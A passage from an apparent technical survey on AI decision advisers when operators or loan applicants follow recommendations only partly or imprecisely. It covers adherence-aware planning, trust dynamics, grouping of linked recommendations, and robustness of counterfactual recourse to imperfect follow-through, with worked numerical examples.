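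In the published examples, the proposed strategy runs from 4,000 to 4,200 seconds, or ten decisions, before the trained agent takes over again. An operator who intended to keep an on-off rule all day would therefore see a forecast that includes the AI's corrections after the first ten decisions. To forecast the results of the operator's own strategy, the designer would have to run that strategy to the end of the period. A grid operator could then say, "I'll accept switching moves, but I won't change the generators unless a line is above 95% of its limit", and see what the 8:00 switching move leads to under that rule.

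People may not follow the strategy they describe, and the language model may misunderstand it. A sensible design would show the operator the rule in plain words before running it, then treat it as one more type in the Bayesian calculation. The rule's probability would then rise if the operator followed it, and the forecast would move towards their actual behaviour if they didn't.

### Strategies that change with experience

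All of these methods become less reliable if the operator's strategy changes. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022) models the probability of acceptance as trust, which depends on two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones. Average trust is α/(α + β). Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a separate fixed amount to β. These amounts and the starting totals are fitted to each participant, so trust may recover quickly after bad advice in one person and hardly at all in another.

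The model that Bhat and Shi used counts a recommendation as a success if its immediate reward is at least as good as the alternative's. Each of their sites was a separate decision, but in the two-step example the same rule would count the first recommended action as a failure, because it earns 0.5 points when the usual one would have earned 1. Trust would then fall just before the second recommendation, when the operator needs it most. Suppose α is 4 and β is 6, so that trust is 0.4 and the first step seems to be worth 2.1 points. If a failure adds 3 to β, trust drops to 4/13, or about 0.31, and the first step is worth only 1.96. A system that measured trust beforehand and held it constant would recommend a step that leaves the operator worse off. A better forecast would update the simulated operator's trust after every step.

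Trust can also fall when the AI and the operator want the same thing. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a very cautious person advised by an equally cautious AI. Trust was generally low because the person judged the AI's advice by the outcome, although the AI had based it on what might happen. Each time the person sent the armoured robot into a building that turned out to be empty, the precaution seemed to have wasted time. A grid operator could similarly lose patience with an assistant that keeps preventing overloads, because the operator never sees the overloads it prevented.

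### When to give a range instead

A single forecast is hard to justify when the answer depends on the designer's starting assumptions. Take the operator who followed through once and failed twice. If the designer assumes the two types from earlier, the first step is worth 1.87 points and looks like bad advice. If the designer instead starts by treating every follow-through probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the same three observations give an average probability of 0.4 and a value of 2.1 points, and the advice looks good.

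The second calculation also leaves much uncertainty because it uses only three observations. There is a 90% chance that the operator's follow-through probability lies between about 0.10 and 0.75, so the first step could be worth anything from 1.65 to 2.63 points. Since that range includes the usual 2, the explainer should show the range and the break-even probability of one in three. But after seven failures and no successes, there would be a 96% chance that the operator's probability is below the break-even point, and a single forecast would be reasonable.

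The explainer should also go back to showing a range when it no longer correctly predicts what the operator will accept, since this suggests the operator's strategy has changed. For the operator who has always refused the first step, it should show the full range of 1.5 to 3, however long the record is, and ask what they would do in S2.

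## Changing the advice so that partial compliance does no harm

An explanation module that has learned an operator's habits may forecast an outcome that counts against the AI's recommendation. Several research groups would correct the recommendation before explaining it.

### Planning for the adherence that operators really have

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet model an operator who follows the recommended policy π with probability p and otherwise follows their own habits, β. Adherence-aware planning looks for the π that earns the most under this mixture of π and β, whereas ordinary planning optimizes π as if p were 1.

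The calculation is no harder than ordinary planning. Let B(s,a) be the immediate reward for taking a in s plus the discounted value of the state that follows, and let B(s,β) be its average over the actions the person would choose by habit. The value of a state is then

V(s) = max_a [ p B(s,a) + (1 − p) B(s,β) ]

and the best recommendation is the action that gives the maximum. Because p is the same for every action, that is simply the action with the highest B. A refusal now doesn't affect the choice, but later refusals do, because the future values inside B come from the same formula and allow for them. In the two-step example, this adviser recommends A2 at the start only if p is above 1/3.

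In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's example of the unfamiliar route, with a discount factor of 0.5, the AI's ordinary plan beats the old habits only if adherence is above 95%. Someone who follows half of the recommendations gets 0.275 instead of the 0.5 they would get from their habits. With a discount factor of 0.99, adherence would have to be above 99.95%. Below these thresholds, an adherence-aware adviser recommends the familiar route.

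Such an adviser can always recommend what the person would do anyway, so its best advice never does worse than the person's habits. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also prove that the same advice is optimal if adherence varies between p and 1 in the most damaging pattern. A designer who is sure that operators follow at least 60% of recommendations in every state can therefore plan for 60%, and higher adherence won't lower the return below the planned level.

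Requiring this in every state is demanding, though. An operator who accepts nearly all switching moves but refuses nearly all generator changes has a minimum adherence rate close to zero, and planning for that minimum gives up most of the AI's help. The protection also doesn't cover overestimates of adherence. If an adviser assumes 96% adherence, it will recommend the unfamiliar route to someone who follows half of its advice, and that person's result will fall back to 0.275.

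The value of p doesn't have to be exact, because the best advice changes only at a few thresholds. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet simulated a machine that wears out in stages and should be sent for repair once it reaches the fifth of eight conditions. If the owner would otherwise never repair it, the ordinary advice is still the best when adherence is at least 88%. Below that, the ordinary advice can earn up to 13.34% less than adherence-aware advice. If the owner already repairs the machine when it breaks down, the ordinary advice earns only about 0.5% less when adherence is at least 35%, and at most 4.01% less when adherence is lower.

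Some advisers can ignore this problem. If a doctor sees a series of unrelated patients and refuses advice about one, the next patient is unaffected. Refusals therefore reduce the benefit of the advice but don't change what the best advice is.

### When refusals depend on the advice

Operators usually refuse some recommendations more often than others. *A Framework for Effective AI Recommendations in Cyber-Physical-Human Systems* (Dave, Bang and Malikopoulos, 2024) simulates an operator who looks after a machine and can produce, inspect the machine, or do a small or major repair. The operator usually follows the AI's recommendations but never does a small repair and keeps producing instead. After a major repair, the operator loses motivation for one step and almost always produces, whatever the AI recommends.

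The AI can observe the quality of the machine's output, but not the machine's true condition or the operator's motivation. Dave and colleagues trained a small network on 10,000 simulated runs to predict the operator's next action from the output quality, the recommendation and whether the operator had followed the previous two recommendations. They then planned with this network instead of assuming that the operator would always obey. The table gives the rewards from 100 simulations under three reward schemes.

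| Reward scheme | Steps | Obedient operator, ordinary advice | Real operator, human-aware advice | Real operator, ordinary advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 14.01 | 8.22 | 2.76 |
| Basic | 20 | 26.49 | 14.47 | 0.73 |
| Small repairs cost more | 20 | 25.61 | 14.78 | 2.87 |
| Producing and inspecting pay more | 20 | 45.43 | 38.07 | 38.01 |

Under the basic scheme, an explanation that assumed obedience would give a total of about 26 points over 20 steps, but the operator would get less than one. Human-aware advice recovers a little over half of the difference. Skipped repairs are probably not the only cause of the shortfall, because ordinary advice does almost as badly when small repairs are too expensive to recommend often. The loss of motivation after major repairs must matter too. In the last row, taking the operator into account makes almost no difference, so the benefit depends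 heavily on the task.

Dave and colleagues prove that the loss from an imperfect model of the human is at most proportional to the model's prediction error, but the bound is loose. With a 10% error, the bound allows a loss of at least 15.8 points in the basic 20-step problem, more than the human-aware adviser earned there.

If people accept some recommendations more readily than others, recommending the best action may not produce the best result. Suppose the best action is worth 10 points and operators accept it 20% of the time, while the next best is worth 8 and they accept it 90% of the time. When they reject a recommendation, they follow their habit, which is worth 4. Recommending the best action then yields 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2 points on average, while recommending the next best yields 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.6. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri's *Managing Human Agents with Compliance-Aware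 Reinforcement Learning* turns this comparison into a general rule for choosing recommendations.

However, the rule in their manuscript values each action using the policy that would be optimal if the AI acted alone, which repeats the original error of assuming full compliance from the next step on. For an operator in the two-step example who accepts each recommendation with probability 0.2, the rule gives A2 a score of 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 and recommends it over the usual course. Recommending A2 actually yields 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.96. Using future values that allow for later refusals, as Grand-Clément and Pauphilet do, corrects the error.

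McLaughlin and Sinchaisri's method for finding where advice is needed is more useful. They apply the performance difference lemma to a person who receives advice, which divides the total loss among the individual decisions. For each decision, they calculate how much the person loses by following their habits and what fraction of that loss the current advice recovers. Decisions with a large loss and a small recovered fraction are "pitfalls", and designers should concentrate on those. The estimate requires records of people acting without advice, which show their habits, and with it. They apply the method to 3,430 rounds played by 490 people in a game about charging an electric car on a long drive.

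Medical researchers have reached the same idea independently. *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026), on treating hepatitis C in patients who also have HIV, argues that rules for allocating treatment may be suboptimal if they assume perfect adherence, so it uses each patient's predicted adherence under each treatment instead. Pulick and Carpenter (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, add that following advice today can affect whether a patient follows it tomorrow. Their planner accounts for this, and in the worst cases its regret (how far it falls short of the best possible plan) is two to three times lower than the next-best method's. They also find that simple rules that don't look ahead are good enough for some types of patient.

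A system with several modes of cooperation needs a model of each. In *From Proposal to Execution*, Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026) separate three things that planning models usually combine: the action the AI proposes, how the person evaluates it, and what happens in the end. The evaluation depends on who has authority and how much attention the person is paying. In advisory mode, the person may accept or reject a suggestion, and an inattentive person may miss it. In authorisation mode, the AI carries out the action itself, but only after the person approves it. Shekhar and colleagues show that the resulting model is still a Markov decision process, so standard planners can solve it. The separation lets a designer revise the model of the operator without changing the model of the grid, though it doesn't make better advice possible in principle. The approach also assumes that the system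 can observe the operator's attention, which would be difficult in a control room.

### Advice that can stay silent

Advice at every step can be annoying, and sometimes it's better to give none. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the AI the option to "defer", which leaves the person to act by habit. Each piece of advice also carries a fixed penalty c, so the AI gives advice only when the expected benefit exceeds c. As a result, it rarely advises an expert or gives advice that the person will almost certainly ignore.

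Chen and colleagues prove that whenever this adviser gives advice, giving the best advice from then on is worth at least c more than giving no more. Raising c therefore limits advice to more critical moments. The adviser also won't start the person on a strategy and stop advising halfway unless the person would finish it unaided, because the value of the first step includes what happens at later steps.

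Withholding advice has another advantage in their model, because recommending an action can make it less likely. A person who refuses a recommendation takes a different action instead. For example, an operator might make a certain switching move 90% of the time by habit, but only 70% of the time when the AI recommends it. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri, who also let the AI withhold advice, assume that recommending an action never makes it less likely. A control room could find out which assumption fits its operators by withholding some recommendations at random and comparing what operators do with and without them.

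The adviser also has to learn how often people accept its advice. When only the adherence levels are unknown, Chen and colleagues' algorithm starts by assuming that people accept everything, and lowers its estimates as refusals accumulate. This optimism makes learning efficient, but it gives the early advice the same fault that the method is meant to remove. In the example of the unfamiliar route, the algorithm would keep recommending that route until there had been enough refusals. In the worst case, the number of episodes with clearly suboptimal advice grows with H²S²A/ε², where H is the number of steps, S the number of states, A the number of actions and ε the tolerated loss. With 10 steps, 100 states, 5 actions and a tolerance of 1 point, that expression equals 5 million. Real problems may need far fewer episodes, but a designer would still want to do most of this learning in a simulator.

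Whether to send advice can also depend on a person's trust. *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (2026) describes a system that sends workers messages such as "take a break to drink water". The system sets how large a drop in a worker's health triggers a message and how often to send one. The probability that a worker complies equals their current level of trust.

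### Grouping recommendations that depend on each other

All of these methods need an estimate of how the operator will respond. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez avoid this by working out which recommendations are safe to follow alone and presenting the others together. For this they use their *strategic link score*, the drop in the probability of an earlier decision (taking action a in state s) when the planner knows in advance that a later decision is unavailable:

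link score = π(a|s) − π′(a|s)

Here π is the planner's normal policy, and π′ is the policy the same planner would choose if the later decision were impossible. In the two-step example, ruling out A2 in S2 makes the planner stop choosing A2 in S1, so the score is 1 − 0 = 1. In the version where A2 always earns 1.5 points, the planner still chooses A2 in S1, so the score is 0.

Their mazes show how this works with several recommendations. If each of two keys opens its own shortcut, picking up one is worthwhile even without the other. But if a single door needs both keys, picking up only one wastes time, and the scores link the two pickups. To group a list of recommendations, the algorithm takes each one in turn and adds every other recommendation whose link score with it is well above zero.

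Hüyük and Doshi-Velez tested this on 100 randomly generated environments. In each, an agent has to get from the first of 10 nodes to the last, and every move costs 1 point. Five shortcuts jump over several nodes, but each works only after the agent has carried out certain preparations at the start, which cost 0.1 points each. The simulated agent uses any shortcut that is open but never prepares one unless somebody recommends it. The researchers compared three ways of presenting the best set of preparations:

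- *Pick-and-choose* lists the preparations separately, and the agent may carry out any of them.
- *All-or-nothing* tells the agent to carry out the whole list or none of it.
- *Strategy-aware* presents linked preparations as a group and lets the agent choose among groups.

If a list contains preparations 1, 2 and 4, for example, and one shortcut needs both 1 and 2, the strategy-aware version offers 1 and 2 together and 4 separately. For each presentation, the researchers calculated the average and worst results over every selection the agent was allowed to make. With pick-and-choose advice, the worst selection tended to leave the agent worse off than without advice. All-or-nothing advice never left the agent worse off, but it brought large improvements only if the agent accepted many changes at once. Strategy-aware advice was just as safe and also helped agents willing to make only a few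 changes.

The safety result depends on the agent keeping each group intact, which the test guaranteed. Real operators may agree to a group at 8:00 and then refuse its second half at 9:30, when they have to pay for the generator. The label at least shows them what they would lose by refusing, but nobody has tested whether this makes them complete the group.

The score can also miss a dependency, as Hüyük and Doshi-Velez acknowledge. Suppose a switching move at 8:00 is worthwhile only if the operator later adjusts either generator B or generator C. Ruling out either adjustment alone doesn't change the plan, because the other is still available. Both scores are therefore zero, and the adviser presents the switching move as safe to take alone, although an operator who refuses both adjustments will regret it. Ruling out both at once would reveal the link, but the number of combinations to check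 grows quickly. When actions are continuous, the designer also has to choose a range to rule out, because forbidding a generator setting of exactly 50 megawatts has no effect if 50.1 is still allowed.

The score also doesn't measure how much harm an incomplete strategy does. If the first step in the two-step example earned 0.99 points instead of 0.5, its link to the second would still score 1, but an operator who stopped halfway would lose only 0.01 points. A designer who wants to warn operators about serious losses should calculate the loss as well as the score.

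In a 2026 version of the paper, Hüyük, Doshi-Velez and two new coauthors add examples from chess and from simulated healthcare and crisis negotiation.

### Offering a set of actions

A system can remove bad choices instead of predicting which ones the operator will make. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) built a system that requires people to choose from a set of actions at each step. An AI agent assigns every action a value, which the system rescales to between 0 and 1. The set contains the best action and every other action whose value is within a tolerance of the best. The system also gives the other values a small random boost so that the results change smoothly with the tolerance. People can choose any action when the tolerance is 1, and the AI effectively decides when it is 0.

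The researchers tested the system with 1,600 people, who each played ten rounds of a game about fighting a forest fire on a grid of 100 tiles. At each step the player puts out one burning tile, and the fire may then spread from the remaining burning tiles to their neighbours. The score is the number of healthy tiles left at the end. They tried tolerances from 0 to 1, with 400 games at each setting.

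With the best tolerance, around 0.1, players scored 29.65% better than players with a free choice. They also did 2.31% better than the AI agent playing alone, although the agent was much better than unaided people. The second difference is small but statistically significant. It suggests people could correct some of the agent's mistakes when their choice was limited to reasonable options.

Action sets also limit how wrong an explanation can be, because every later choice comes from a set of nearly equivalent actions. If the value of every permitted action is within Δ of the best one, a forecast that assumes the operator will follow the AI's own policy can be too high by at most γΔ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95 and Δ = 0.1, that limit is 1.9 points, even if the operator picks the worst permitted action every time. The small losses still add up over a long task, and the limit holds only if the AI's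 value estimates are accurate.

This is no longer advice in the ordinary sense, because the person can't refuse it. An operator who knows something the software doesn't might find that the right action isn't on the list. A grid company would probably insist on an override, and then we would again have to ask what happens when people use it. Straitouri and colleagues list other limits: they used one tolerance for every situation, the method requires separate actions instead of a continuous range, and they tested it only on a simple game.

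### What safer advice gives up

Critics can object that an adviser that plans for disobedience may never mention the best plan. An operator with a follow-through probability of 0.3 would hear only about the usual course, worth 2 points. This operator may have abandoned earlier plans because nobody explained that the reward came from the second step, and would have followed through for 3 points if told. An adviser that stops recommending such plans also stops collecting evidence on whether the operator would follow them, so its low estimate of adherence may never change.

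Adjusted advice can also become insincere, in that it no longer recommends the action the person should take. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) considers people who respond to advice in their own way rather than simply accepting or rejecting it, such as drivers whose assistance system recommends an acceleration. If a driver brakes half as hard as recommended, the system can correct for this by recommending twice the braking needed. But a driver who follows that recommendation exactly will brake far too hard. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model, higher adherence than expected does no such harm, but that guarantee doesn't extend to exaggerated advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) extends the idea to an adviser that anticipates how the person will combine its recommendation with a competing AI's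 advice, and chooses the recommendation accordingly. Once people realise that the recommendations are exaggerated, they may discount them even more.

Correcting the advice does not correct the explanation that comes with it. An adherence-aware adviser rightly recommends the first step to an operator with p = 0.5, but if the explanation still forecasts 3 points, it is wrong by 0.75.

Adherence-aware planning already produces an accurate figure for the explanation. To choose its recommendation, the planner has to calculate B(s,a), which is what the operator can expect after accepting, allowing for later refusals. For this operator it is 2.25 points. The designer only has to avoid reporting V(s) instead, because an operator reading the explanation wants to know what happens if they accept, and V(s) also averages over the chance that they refuse the first step. Here V(s) is 2.125.

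When an operator rarely follows through, the adviser can recommend the usual course and still offer the ambitious plan. It can present the plan's two linked steps as a single alternative, with separate forecasts for completing both and for stopping halfway. If the operator completes both steps, the adviser gets the evidence it needs to raise its estimate of p.

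## Counterfactual advice that people carry out imperfectly

People can also accept a recommendation but carry it out inexactly. For example, an operator might raise a generator's output by 45 megawatts when the AI recommended 50. Most research on this problem concerns loans rather than power grids, and comes from *algorithmic recourse*, a field that works out what people should change to reverse an automated decision.

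In an example from *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026), a bank rejects Mario's application for a home renovation loan, and he may want to know why and how to get a loan next time. A counterfactual explanation names changes that would have led to approval, such as "if your income were $5,000 higher, you would have received the loan". *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which popularised these explanations, defines them by the score a person would have received if certain variables had been different and "all other variables had remained constant".

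When people change one thing about their circumstances, the rest rarely stays constant. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) mentions a mortgage applicant who switches to a better-paid job, then no longer qualifies because the job is too new. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) adds that a person's unobserved circumstances may differ before and after the change. The bank's threshold can also move, as in Jabbari's *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (2026), which considers applicants who compete for limited resources, so that the threshold rises when many of them follow their recommendations.

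Even if none of this happens, the promise holds only if the person makes exactly the changes named. *Probabilistically Robust Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a person who needs a raise of $500 and gets $499.95.

### Why the smallest change fails half the time

Suppose a bank scores each applicant with f(x) = w·x + b, where x lists the applicant's features and w lists the weights of those features. The bank approves the loan if the score is above zero. Most recourse methods look for the smallest change that reverses a refusal, so they recommend a point x′ just past the boundary between refusal and approval. The score at x′ is the margin, m.

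The applicant aims for x′ but ends up at x′ + ε, where the error in each feature is normal and independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The new score is

f(x′ + ε) = m + w·ε

A weighted sum of independent normal errors is also normal. Its standard deviation here is σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The bank refuses again if w·ε is below −m, which has probability

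P(refusal) = Φ(−m/(σ‖w‖))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With no margin, this is Φ(0), or 50%. It doesn't help to be careful, because an applicant with tiny errors is still equally likely to land on either side. To bring the failure rate down to 10%, the margin has to be 1.28σ‖w‖, which means going 1.28σ further than the smallest change.

For example, take a bank that uses two features with weights 3 and 4, so that ‖w‖ is 5, and an applicant with a score of −10. The boundary is then 10/5 = 2 units away. If σ is 0.5, the applicant needs these changes:

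| Failure rate | Margin in score | Total change |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2.00 |
| 35% | 0.96 | 2.19 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 2.64 |
| 5% | 4.1 | 2.82 |
| 1% | 5.8 | 3.16 |

The lower the failure rate already is, the more extra change it takes to reduce it further. Going from 50% to 35% takes 0.19 units of extra change, while going from 10% to 1% takes 0.52. The required change is also larger for an applicant who can't change both features. An applicant who can change only the feature with weight 4 needs 2.5 units to reach the boundary and 3.3 for a 10% failure rate.

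### Letting the applicant set the failure rate

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested four standard recourse methods on data about incomes, credit and criminal defendants. When they added normally distributed errors to the recommended changes, average failure rates reached 50%, and the highest rate was 61%. With a linear classifier, a point on the approved side can't fail more than 50% of the time, but it can fail more often if a curved boundary puts refusals on several sides of it. *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent* (2025) found similar fragility in heart recordings. At one noise level, fewer than 40% of the counterfactuals from two methods remained valid, while more than 65% of the original recordings kept their classification.

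Pawelczyk and colleagues tested errors with a standard deviation of a tenth of each feature's full range, which seems large for people who nearly carry out the advice. Smaller errors would not make a recommendation on the boundary reliable, but people would need to change less to reach a safe margin beyond it.

The researchers' own method, PROBE, lets the applicant choose a maximum failure rate r. It searches for the point x′ that minimises

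L(x′) = λ₁ max(0, Δ(x′) − r) + λ₂ ℓ(f(x′), s) + λ₃ d(x, x′)

Here Δ(x′) is the estimated failure rate, so the first term applies a penalty only when this rate is above r. The second term keeps the score close to a target s, and the third keeps the change small. The λs set the balance between them. The search starts from the applicant's current features and moves in small steps until the decision has flipped and the estimated failure rate is no higher than r.

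For a linear classifier, the formula above gives Δ. For a neural network, which PROBE treats as roughly linear near x′, it replaces w with the network's gradient at x′. For a collection of decision trees, PROBE first trains a single tree to approximate them. That tree divides the possible feature values into boxes, and PROBE adds up the chances of landing in each box that leads to approval.

The results below are for neural networks with r at 35%. The cost is the total change across all features, with each feature's full range counting as 1.

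| Data | Smallest-change method: failure rate | Cost | PROBE: failure rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 50% | 0.30 | 35% | 1.43 |
| COMPAS (defendants) | 46% | 0.20 | 33% | 0.80 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 43% | 0.26 | 25% | 0.47 |

PROBE met its target, but the changes it recommended were roughly two to five times as large and still failed at least a quarter of the time. ROAR, a competing method that guards against worst cases, almost never failed on the Adult Income data. For the neural network, however, its recommended changes had an average total size of 19.8, which is more than an applicant could achieve by moving all 14 attributes in the data across their full ranges.

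*Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines* (Abeyrathna, El Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2026) lets the user choose how confident the classifier should be in the approval. This also creates a margin, but 80% confidence doesn't mean that 80% of applicants will succeed. In logistic regression, 80% confidence corresponds to a score of about 1.39, which would leave a 29% chance of refusal in the two-feature example. *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* (2023) suggests instead recommending a whole region in which every point reverses the decision, so that applicants can see how much imprecision the advice allows.

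### Errors that add up

Saving more money and paying off a debt can take months, and something can go wrong at each stage. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds*, therefore add noise at every step. The variance of the error in step i is

σ_i² = (size of step i / u) × σ²

where u is a standard step size and σ² is the variance for a step of that size. Larger changes therefore collect more noise. With the values in their tests, a total change of 0.5 collects a variance of 0.01, the same as the single dose of noise in the PROBE experiments.

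They also make realistic errors more likely by multiplying the normal distribution by the density of the data, so the errors tend to pull people towards places where many others already are. For example, if income and savings usually rise together, a person who misses the plan is unlikely to end up with an unusual combination of the two. The order of the steps matters too, because the noise at each step depends on where the person has got to.

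Their method, ROSE, treats recourse as a Markov decision process in which each action changes one feature. It learns a policy that gets a large reward for reaching an approved point with an estimated failure rate below 25%. Like the adherence-aware advisers, it plans for later steps that may not go as intended. The table compares the version of ROSE that plans for accumulated noise with three other methods. One of them, DiCE, generates a varied set of changes and isn't designed for robustness.

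| Data and method | Applicants given a valid recommendation | Cost | Failure rate, one-off normal noise | Failure rate, accumulated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, smallest change | 100% | 0.46 | 50% | 75% |
| German Credit, DiCE | 100% | 1.12 | 23% | 32% |
| German Credit, PROBE | 100% | 1.38 | 24% | 70% |
| German Credit, ROSE | 71% | 0.54 | 6% | 23% |
| Adult Income, smallest change | 100% | 0.29 | 50% | 68% |
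| Adult Income, DiCE | 100% | 1.10 | 18% | 45% |
| Adult Income, PROBE | 99% | 12.24 | 35% | 47% |
| Adult Income, ROSE | 100% | 0.22 | 8% | 4% |

On the German Credit data, PROBE's failure rate rose from 24% with one-off noise to 70% with accumulated noise. Xuan and colleagues attribute the rise to the larger changes PROBE recommends for safety, which accumulate more noise. That can't fully explain it, because a larger change adds margin faster than it adds noise. In the two-feature example, if the variance grows in proportion to the change and σ is still 0.5 for a change of 2 units, a 10% failure rate requires a change of 2.75 units instead of 2.64. The pull towards crowded regions probably causes more of the failures, since PROBE failed 66% of the time even with realistic one-off noise.

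ROSE does very well on Adult Income, but PROBE may not have worked properly in that comparison, since the changes it recommended were more than eight times as large as those Pawelczyk and colleagues reported for the same data. On German Credit, ROSE found no valid recommendation for 29% of applicants. If those applicants count as failures, ROSE gets about 55% of all applicants approved and DiCE about 68%, although the changes DiCE recommends are twice as large.

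### Stopping early and asking again

These tests assume that people work through a fixed list without checking their progress. A real applicant might pay off two of four credit cards, apply again, be refused, and get new advice. In *Iterative Partial Fulfillment of Counterfactual Explanations*, Zhou (2023) models this with an effort level between 0 and 1. At 0.5, the applicant moves every numerical feature halfway to its recommended value and makes each categorical change, such as a new occupation, with probability one half.

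If the system always recommends the nearest acceptable point, stopping early does no harm. That point remains the nearest as the applicant moves towards it, so the advice stays the same and the total effort is never more than that of making all the changes at once. A margin can even save effort. In the two-feature example, making 99% of each change isn't enough when there is no margin, but with a margin of 3.2 the bank approves the loan once the applicant has made 76% of each change.

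Many systems, however, only search for a nearby point, and their advice can change after every attempt. Zhou describes an applicant with $20,000 in savings and $2,000 of debt who is advised to reach $40,000 in savings and $4,000 of debt. The applicant gets halfway, to $30,000 and $3,000, and is then advised to reach $10,000 and $1,000. Getting halfway to this new target returns the applicant to the original $20,000 and $2,000.

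In tests on the Adult Income and German Credit data, most simulated applicants who made at least 30% of the recommended changes each time eventually succeeded. With some methods on Adult Income, they had to change up to 80% more in total than if they had fully followed the first recommendation. On German Credit, two of the three methods required less total change when applicants took smaller steps, probably because their recommendations went well past the model's decision boundary.

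### A guarantee that advice does no harm

One theoretical result seems to make much of this caution unnecessary. Vo, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, study people who change their features in response to an explanation. Their main example is car insurance, where a lower predicted risk g means a lower premium, but changes such as buying a safer car have a cost c. A response x is *non-harmful* if it leaves the person no worse off than their starting point x₀:

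−g(x) − c(x₀, x) ≥ −g(x₀)

Explanations that approximate the insurer's model can leave customers worse off. Suppose the predicted risk is x², and a customer at x = 5 sees a straight-line approximation in which each unit of reduction in x lowers the risk by 10. If the first three units cost 9 each and further ones cost more, the customer moves to x = 2, expecting to lower the risk by 30 at a cost of 27. The risk falls by only 21, from 25 to 4, so the customer loses 6. In a simulation with 100 people, explanations from LIME, a popular approximation method, left 95% of the people worse off.

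An *action recommendation* gives the person new feature values and the model's exact prediction for those values. In the same simulation, these recommendations harmed nobody, even though Vo and colleagues generated them at random. The simulated people follow a rule from *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior* (2020). They adopt the recommendation if it is at least as good for them as staying put, and otherwise change nothing. Because they know the results of both options, they can't end up worse off.

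Vo and colleagues then prove that action recommendations can produce every non-harmful response. If some other explanation leads a person to a non-harmful response, the insurer can instead recommend that response directly and state its true prediction. The person adopts it because it is at least as good as changing nothing. To extend this result from individual explanations to general methods, they also assume that people with the same recorded features respond identically to the same explanation.

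Both proofs assume that people either adopt the recommendation exactly or change nothing. Vo and colleagues defend this as a minimal assumption of rationality, since people who don't know the model have little reason to try burdensome changes with unknown results. They also discuss people who reject a recommendation and try something else, but not people who try to follow it and fall short.

### What partial adoption does to the guarantee

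Suppose a loan is worth 10 points to the applicant in the two-feature example, and each unit of planned change subtracts 3. The smallest successful change subtracts 6, so an applicant who makes it exactly gains 4. Under the rule, they will adopt it, and by the theorem, it can't harm them. But an applicant who lands just short of the boundary loses nearly 6 points and gets no loan. With normal errors, applicants fall short half the time, so the average result is 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1, which is worse than if they had ignored the recommendation.

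A margin can fix this. With a failure rate of 10%, the planned change costs 7.92 and the average gain is 9 − 7.92 = 1.08. A 35% failure rate gives a small average loss, while a 1% rate gives an average gain of only 0.41 because the planned change costs so much more. The average gain is highest at a failure rate of about 8%.

Partial adoption is safer when the outcome improves gradually. If the predicted risk and the cost are both convex, meaning that their graphs never bend downwards, then stopping anywhere on the straight line to a non-harmful recommendation is also non-harmful. The insurance example meets this condition, but a yes-or-no loan decision doesn't. Even when the condition is met, the guarantee no longer applies if a person completes one recommended change and skips another, because they have left the straight line.

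Vo and colleagues also tested recommendations on the German Credit data, but their simulated applicants valued a higher predicted probability of being a good credit risk rather than the loan itself. An applicant who fell just short of approval would therefore have received nearly the full benefit, so the test could not have revealed the problem.

The bank could give a weaker guarantee by replacing the exact promise with a forecast that allows for errors. If it told the applicant that aiming for 2.64 units of change leads to a loan nine times out of ten, the applicant could compare an average gain of 1.08 with changing nothing. Choosing the better option would then do no harm on average, although one in ten applicants who made the changes would still not get a loan. This proposal combines the two lines of research, and neither has proved it. It also requires a realistic value for σ, which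 the bank can't get from its own model. Pawelczyk, Xuan, Zhou and their colleagues all simulated the people in their experiments, so their results don't show how large real applicants' errors are.

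## How operators respond to explanations, and why that matters

The best explanation for an operator depends partly on facts about people that we can't learn from simulations. If operators follow nearly every later recommendation, an explanation that assumes they will does little harm. But if the explanation itself changes how often they follow recommendations, even a forecast learned from their past behaviour can be wrong.

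### How often people follow advice

Compliance varies a lot between settings. In a field experiment that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite, merchants overrode 71% of the recommendations they received, while laboratory volunteers tend to follow most of theirs.

Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, ran a laboratory study with a setup somewhat like a control room. One person supervised six simulated drones searching a town for missing people. The drones flew their own search patterns, but the operator had to confirm suspected sightings, deal with malfunctions and choose settings such as altitude. An adviser suggested up to three actions at a time. Of the 40 participants, the first group worked without the adviser and supplied training data. Each person in the second group did two 20-minute missions with the adviser and two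 without.

With the adviser, operators changed the search settings 6.75 times per mission on average, and 4.25 of those changes came from its advice. Without it, they made 2.25 changes, so the advice seems to have added to the changes operators made on their own initiative without replacing them. Operators with the adviser also found 20% more targets. Barr and colleagues write that operators followed the recommendations in most instances, but give no acceptance rate. Operators also handled many sightings that weren't on the adviser's list, partly because the list took a few seconds to update, so some deviations have nothing to do with distrust.

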